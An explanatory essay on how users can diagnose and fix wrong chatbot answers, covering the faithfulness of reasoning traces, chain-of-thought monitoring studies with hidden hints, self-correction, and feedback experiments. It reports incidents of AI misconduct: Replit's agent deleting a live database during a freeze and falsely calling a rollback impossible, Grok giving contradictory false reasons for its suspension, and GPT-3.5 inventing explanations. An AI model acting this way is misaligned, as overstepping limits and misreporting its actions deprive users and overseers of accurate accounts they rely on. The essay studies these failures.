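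The steps that led to an answer may be easier to identify when the answer is wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step in a reasoning trace changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, then trained other LLMs to pick out the important steps from the text alone. These LLMs did reasonably well on wrong answers and poorly on right ones. Ordinary readers have no such training, but the traces behind wrong answers seem to contain some usable clues.

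### When the model needs the steps

The best reason to trust a reasoning trace is that the model could not have reached the answer without it. An LLM does a limited amount of computation for each token, so to carry out a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalises this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure and finds that the limit has grown only slowly in recent years among models with published weights.

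METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how models use hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models maths problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, this time with a clue to the answer. A model that now got the problem right must have used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out. In one, an email contained a puzzle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply explained that adding 4 to the puzzle's solution gives the answer to the maths problem. The model had to add 3 and 8 to get 11, then add 4 to get 15.

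METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written steps. Only three were plausible cases of a model using the clue without showing the steps or mentioning the clue. This standard is looser than the one in Anthropic's test, because a model passes if it writes "3 + 8 = 11" without explaining where the numbers came from. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even when the clues were difficult. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have encouraged the models to mention the clues.

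Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models. Simple hints stated the answer. Harder hints had to be decoded, such as "the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4", with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C. GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints 38 percentage points more often than it chose those answers with no hint. With the harder hints, the difference was at most 5 points for every model. The drop may be partly because models ignored hints that took effort to decode.

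The boundary also differs between models. Most of the 11 needed written steps to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Even if a user would do a calculation on paper, she can't assume that the model had to write it out.

A trace that omits a hint can still contain part of the true cause of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. The professor's opinion may lead a model to write an argument for C, which may then lead it to answer C. In experiments on small models, they found that traces that never mentioned the hint still carried some of its influence to the answer. When they let one model try 16 times, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the professor rose to almost 90 per cent. But extra attempts made little difference for hints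 hidden in the question's formatting, so incompleteness doesn't explain every omission.

An incomplete trace can still seriously hinder diagnosis. If the user refutes the argument for C, the professor's opinion is still in the input and can lead the assistant to produce another argument.

Long calculations are where she has most reason to trust the steps. Suppose she buys three pairs of headphones at £79 each with 15 per cent off, and the assistant writes:

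3 × 79 = 227

227 × 0.85 = 192.95

The first line should give 237, and the right total is £201.45. The wrong total is exactly what the slip in the first line would produce, so the slip is very probably the cause. If the model had reached £201.45 despite the slip, it would evidently have got it some other way. The same reasoning applies to the 97-step calculation in which a student traced a wrong answer to a faulty subtraction.

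She has much less reason to trust the steps when the model could have answered without them, as with a remembered fact such as "30 days", a yes-or-no judgement or a choice between familiar options. She also has less reason to trust them if the product shows only a summary, which may leave out the step containing the mistake. A step that mentions an outside influence, such as a saved note, is worth checking, but the absence of such a step is weak evidence that there was no influence.

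### Correcting the wrong reason

Suppose the assistant has a saved note that the customer likes short answers that leave out exceptions. When she asks about the headphones, this note leads the model to omit the sale terms. The note doesn't appear in the trace, which reads, "Headphones are electronics. Electronics have a 30-day return period. So she has 30 days."

The shop tells her that the right answer is 14 days. She reads the trace and decides that the assistant has put headphones in the wrong category:

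| What she does | Reason in the new trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tells it that headphones are accessories | The general returns page covers accessories | 30 days |
| Tells it that sale items have 14 days | The customer has given the period for sale items | 14 days |
| Asks in a new chat, a month later, about a coat from the sale | Coats are clothing, which has a 30-day period | 30 days |
| Deletes the note and asks about the coat again | The sale terms replace the usual 30 days | 14 days |

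Her first correction removes the stated reason, and the model gives another reason for the same answer, as Gemini did with the river and the salt flat. Her second correction gets the right answer because she supplies it. She may think she has taught the assistant about sales, but the note is still there, and the assistant makes the same error again with the coat.

The case is invented, and a real assistant might well respond better to the first correction. But Gema and colleagues' results suggest that traces tend to omit influences like a preference in saved notes. If she had seen no reasoning, she might have looked through the assistant's settings for a cause. Instead, the trace gave her a plausible cause, so she focused on the headphones' category.

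## Do asking why, correcting and retrying repair the answer?

If a customer can't work out from the trace why the assistant told her 30 days, she can ask it. Suppose she types, "Why did you say 30 days? The shop told me 14." The assistant apologises, agrees that the period is 14 days and adds, "I overlooked the terms for sale items." She can't tell from this explanation what went wrong, because the assistant could have written it if the shop had never loaded the sale terms, if the retriever had missed them, or if the model had answered from its training.

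### A deleted database and a suspended account

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-English instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes to live systems. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty.

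In posts that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Lemkin recalls that the agent also told him he couldn't get the data back. It called a *rollback*, which restores an earlier version of a database, "impossible in this case", but the rollback worked.

The agent's account was only partly reliable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but the claim about the rollback was false, and a user who believed it would have given up on data he could still recover. Nobody can check the agent's explanation of "panic", and it doesn't suggest anything to fix. Masad explained that an agent working on the development version of the software had deleted data from the live one. His explanation is more useful, and counts as a diagnosis, because it identifies a change that would have prevented the loss. Replit then made that change by separating the two databases automatically. Lemkin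 told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he knows now.

Grok's explanations were even less consistent in August 2025, after X briefly suspended its account. Gizmodo (2025) collected three replies. In one, Grok blamed "inappropriate posts" that xAI had since removed. In another, which Gizmodo could not verify, it blamed its own statement that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza. In the third, it denied that the suspension had happened. It also called a screenshot of the suspension "a fake", according to Rizwan (2025) in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* In a post quoted by The Hill, Elon Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended."

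Musk's own explanation is vague, but his second point is very likely right. The suspension happened outside the model, so Grok could give the real reason only if someone had put it in the model's input or posted it where Grok could find it. A user who asked once got one confident reason and would have had to compare it with other replies to see that the reasons conflicted.

### An explanation is another answer

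When the customer asks "why?", the software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model generates an explanation the same way it generated "30 days". Unlike MYCIN, the model has no record of its steps to look up.

The model may still have some information about how it arrived at "30 days", because to continue the conversation it processes its earlier answer again or reuses saved results from the first time. But ordinary training does little to teach a model to report this information accurately. Trainers can reward an explanation for sounding sensible, but they rarely know the true cause of an answer, so they can't reward the explanation for matching it.

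Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the total and another that finds its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The sum was right and the explanation was plausible, but it did not match the calculation they had traced.

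Models seem to be better at judging a piece of text than at recalling what produced it. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised that a step it had written was invalid. The customer may therefore learn more by asking what is wrong with the 30-day answer than by asking why the assistant gave it. To see how little a stated reason proves, she can ask the assistant why it told her 45 days, which it never did. It may well give a reason for that too.

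A chatbot's admission of doubt can be useful even when its explanation isn't. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* suggests asking chatbots how confident they are when the question is important. They may misjudge their confidence, but low confidence is a good sign that the user shouldn't trust the answer. High confidence means much less if the chatbot tends to be overconfident.

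Companies are also trying to train models to admit faults. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* describes one example. This training should work best for misconduct that trainers can verify, such as running a forbidden command, and less well for an error such as misstating a returns period.

### Arguing with a chatbot

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models. For the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched it for people who pointed out a factual error and had to object again after the chatbot replied. Erdal found 24 such conversations and analysed six in detail. The six date from 2023, and current assistants would probably get many of the same facts right. The search left out everyone whose first correction worked, so the 24 conversations can't show how often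 corrections succeed.

GPT-4 gave one user the wrong catalogue number for the asteroid Perdix, 11195 instead of 8758, and accepted the user's correction. The user then asked, "did you hallucinate?" The chatbot denied this and attributed the mistake to "an error in the information provided", then to an error in processing. Finally, it said it might have mixed up two separate pieces of information. That is a reasonable guess, but it would fit many errors and didn't help the user prevent another one.

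Another user reported three dead links to a laptop maker's support page. GPT-3.5's explanation was that the link "may have changed since I last checked". Erdal points out that the model had never checked any link. Anyone who believed this explanation would have blamed the laptop maker's website for addresses the model had made up.

A chatbot may also agree with whatever cause the user proposes. One user's links for downloading software kept failing, so the user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" GPT-3.5 replied, "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading the user. Erdal calls this *performative accountability*, because the reply takes the form of a confession in response to an accusation. GPT-3.5 didn't mention a likelier cause, which was the user's instruction in the first message to play a character who makes up answers it doesn't know.

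Correcting an answer can take a lot of work. One user wanted a paragraph on *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian court case about a patient of sound mind who wanted doctors to disconnect her respirator. GPT-3.5 wrote that it was about a woman whom doctors had sterilised without her consent. The user started a new chat, and the chatbot instead described a 17-year-old whose parents refused to let her have blood transfusions. When the user replied that the case was about the right to withdraw medical care, the chatbot described a woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagreed. The user objected that the patient had made the choice herself. The chatbot agreed, but then wrote that she was in a coma and unable to decide.

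The user finally pasted in about 175 words from an authoritative account, and the next summary was accurate. But the chatbot then repeated part of the error in a paragraph on the moral issues, writing that Nancy B.'s parents had disagreed with her decision, although the pasted text said her family had come to accept it. The earlier false versions were still in the conversation, and the model may have drawn on them. The user asked for a version that left out the family and got one, then returned to the same chat 11 hours later to write more about the case.

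GPT-3.5 apparently had very little information about Nancy B., which would explain why the short corrections failed. Each one replaced a single detail and left the model to make up the rest. Starting a new chat removed the false text but did not supply the missing facts.

Telling a chatbot only that it is wrong gives it even less information for correcting its answer. Another user quoted lines from the hymn "Babylon is Fallen", and GPT-3.5 named a different hymn. The user objected twice without giving the title and got two more wrong titles. When the user gave the right title, the chatbot rejected it.

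### Which causes can each tactic fix?

The headphones customer has at least seven ways to try again:

| What she does | What it could fix | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the question, with "clearance" for "sale" | A search that missed the right page | A page that the shop never loaded |
| Adds facts, such as where she bought the headphones and that they were in the sale | A question that left out something important | A model that has no information about the shop's sale terms |
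| Pastes in the sale terms | Terms missing from the collection or the training text | A hidden instruction to leave out exceptions |
| States the correction: "It's 14 days" | This answer | The original cause, which may also affect her next question |
| Asks "Are you sure?" | A slip that the model can recognise on a second look | Missing information |
| Starts a new chat | An earlier error that influenced later replies | Saved notes, the system prompt and missing pages |
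| Asks the same question several times and compares | An unlucky draw | Anything that pushes every answer towards 30 days |

A user can sometimes infer the cause from which fix works, provided she changes one thing at a time. If the model answers 14 days when she pastes in the sale terms, and still answers 30 when she asks again without them, it probably lacked the terms or wasn't using them. If she also starts a new chat and rewords her question, she may get the right answer but won't know which change produced it.

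### What a correction adds

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much feedback helps a model fix a wrong answer. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each, in four different ways. In one example, Gemini removed the condition that limited a deletion command to inactive accounts, so it would delete every account.

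A model then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with feedback about the error and once without. The researchers did the same with 1,000 cases from real conversations, using what the users themselves had written as the feedback. Another model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem:

| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
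| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B (a small model) | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped both models, especially the small one. The figures for planted errors may overstate how well Gemini 3 Flash did, because that model planted the errors. The figures for real conversations are less reliable, because the judge's verdicts there agreed only weakly with human ones. Those verdicts also measured whether the revision addressed the user's complaint, which it could do without making the answer correct.

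The middle column comes closest to a success rate for "Are you sure?", because the model got a second chance without learning what was wrong. It is probably too optimistic for everyday use. The researchers asked for an improved answer, which suggests that the old one had a problem, and they planted errors only in answers that had been good. A customer who asks "Are you sure?" also doesn't know whether the answer is wrong. The question might lead the model to change a correct answer, and the experiment did not measure how often that happens.

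### Errors in the model's own words

Whether a model corrects an error can depend on who seems to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, as if the model had written them, and then let the model continue. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the inserted answer was 3. The model pointed out that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the 3 was in its own reply.

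Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80 per cent of the errors in users' messages but only 28 per cent of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65 per cent (1 − 0.28/0.80). The average was 64.5 per cent for 14 open models without special training to reason at length. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a blind spot, of 41.4 per cent.

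This suggests that the customer could open a new chat and present the answer as her own idea, for example, "I think I have 30 days to return headphones from the sale. Is that right?" This seems to work much less well on real errors than on planted ones. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes to them as someone else's, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. If a model gave a wrong answer because it lacked the facts, repeating the answer in a new chat doesn't supply them.

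Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that models learn from. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, hardly ever appeared in most ordinary training sets, but they were common in examples written by reasoning models, with a median of 170 per example in one large set. Inserting "Wait" right after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Users of ordinary chat apps can't insert a word mid-reply, but reasoning models often write such words themselves, which should make their blind spot smaller.

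The test also doesn't quite match a real correction. When the customer types "Are you sure?", the error is in the model's earlier reply, but the model answers in a new one. Tsui did not separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of starting a new reply. If starting a new reply helps the model correct itself, a question from the user may help more than Tsui's blind spot results suggest.

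### Asking again and comparing

Asking the same question in several new chats shows whether the answer depends on chance. Suppose the model independently gives the right answer, 14 days, with probability p in each chat, and otherwise gives 30 days. Two answers then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and at least two of three answers are right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Why she first got 30 days | Chance of 14 days each time (p) | Two answers disagree | At least two of three give 14 days |
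|---|---|---|---|
| An unlucky draw | 70% | 42% | 78% |
| The model strongly favours 30 days | 5% | 10% | 1% |

In the first case, taking the most common answer is a good repair. In the second, all three answers will be 30 days about 86 per cent of the time, and the customer will probably take this as confirmation. So although disagreement is a good reason to check an answer, getting the same answer each time is only weak evidence that it is right.

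In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to several answers to the same question. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three AI-written passages, and then answered questions about them. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany.

Of the people who read a single passage, or several that agreed, 57 had first given a different answer from the AI's, and 54 of them switched to the AI's answer. Eighteen of those who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, people were more willing to keep their own view, but 38 of 54 still switched to the majority answer, whether or not it was right.

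Conflicting passages also lowered people's opinion of the AI. They improved people's scores on the questions, after adjustment for factors such as how many of the passages were right. The improvement was clear with two passages, but there was no significant effect with three. Seeing two answers may therefore be enough to make people read carefully, but it doesn't tell them which one is right, and one participant asked, "How do you know which one is accurate?"

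The customer could ask another AI to choose, but that can fail too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the one without had not, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro pick the better answer, counting ties as failures. With Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it picked the fixed one in 54.6 per cent of the cases with planted errors and 34 per cent of those from real conversations. It did better with the small model's revisions, at 80.9 and 54 per cent. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash was worse at judging revisions for questions where it had needed feedback itself, so a second AI is least helpful with the errors that are hardest to spot.

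### When the question leaves something out

Sometimes the model could have given the right answer, but the user didn't tell it enough. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults, summarised in EMJ's *AI Medical Assistants Fail due to User Misinterpretation*. Participants read a medical scenario written by doctors, named conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

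| | Models working alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified relevant conditions | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with an AI assistant did no better than the control group. EMJ says this was because participants often left out information and often misunderstood the replies. It doesn't report how much each problem contributed, and we can't work that out from the headline figures. If people gave the model enough information 40 per cent of the time and understood 86 per cent of the good replies, about 34 per cent would succeed. The result would be the same if 90 per cent gave enough information and 38 per cent of them understood the reply.

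These two problems need different fixes. An assistant can reduce omissions by first asking questions, such as whether a headache came on suddenly. If people misunderstand a good reply, the assistant needs to write more clearly. Asking the model to try again wouldn't reliably fix either problem. The models in the study are old, but even a perfect model can't use a symptom the patient never mentions.

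The headphones customer can reread her question to check whether she left out "in the sale". An omission like that is one of the few causes of a wrong answer that she can inspect directly.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Users might avoid some errors if they knew which questions a model tends to get wrong. Experience alone seems to teach them to use AI less, but not to be especially wary of a system that fails at easy tasks. In Anthis, Cha and colleagues' *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people used AI less for making diagrams after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

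Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied whether direct teaching works better. A pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and if the model often fails on questions that fit it. They measure these as

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

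Suppose a shop's assistant gets 40 out of 200 questions wrong, including 20 of the 30 about sale goods. The rule "Don't rely on the assistant for sale goods" covers 20 of the 40 errors, so its coverage is 50 per cent. Its error ratio is 20 wrong answers to 10 right ones, or 2. The researchers treated an error ratio of 0.5, which means one answer in three is wrong, as high enough to teach, so this rule would easily qualify.

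An earlier study taught people such patterns and found that they answered no more questions correctly with an LLM's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may rightly distrust the model and still not know the answer, so they tested whether people could predict when the model would fail. Twenty people, recruited from the researchers' own network, made these predictions for 20 multiple-choice questions before and after learning about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen improved, and people without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it.

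Practice may explain some of the gain, because the participants saw the same questions both times and there was no comparison group without teaching. Teaching also made some judgements worse. Accuracy in predicting the model's failures rose from 13 to 87 per cent for questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent for moral scenarios. The researchers think people applied some descriptions to the wrong questions.

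The lessons may not last, because models fail on different kinds of questions. In a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups of questions that met the threshold, accounting for 37.6 per cent of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, accounting for 11.2 per cent. As models improve, fewer of their errors may fall into patterns broad enough to teach.

### Rewriting error messages

*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether clearer error messages help people repair code. The 103 participants, who had some experience with Python, received a short program containing one fault. Some saw Python's standard error message. Others saw an LLM's rewrite of it, either as brief advice on what to do or as a longer explanation of the likely cause.

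People rated the brief version as clearer and less demanding than the standard message. The longer version also got better ratings on several measures, though less consistently. The share who fixed the program within three attempts was:

| | Standard message | Brief advice | Longer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled programmers | 46% | 54% | 42% |
| More skilled programmers | 68% | 82% | 90% |

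None of these differences was statistically significant, but each group was small (the 68 and 90 per cent are 15 of 22 people and 19 of 21), so rewriting may still have an effect. But the less skilled programmers, who presumably needed the most help, did no better with the longer explanation that the researchers had designed to give extra support.

Retrying didn't help much either. Most participants fixed the program on their first attempt or not at all.

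The rewritten messages looked most useful for one program where Python's message pointed to the wrong line. Three of the nine people who saw Python's message fixed the program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw a rewritten message that identified the right line. The groups were too small for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that people may gain more from learning where a fault is than from reading a clearer description of it.
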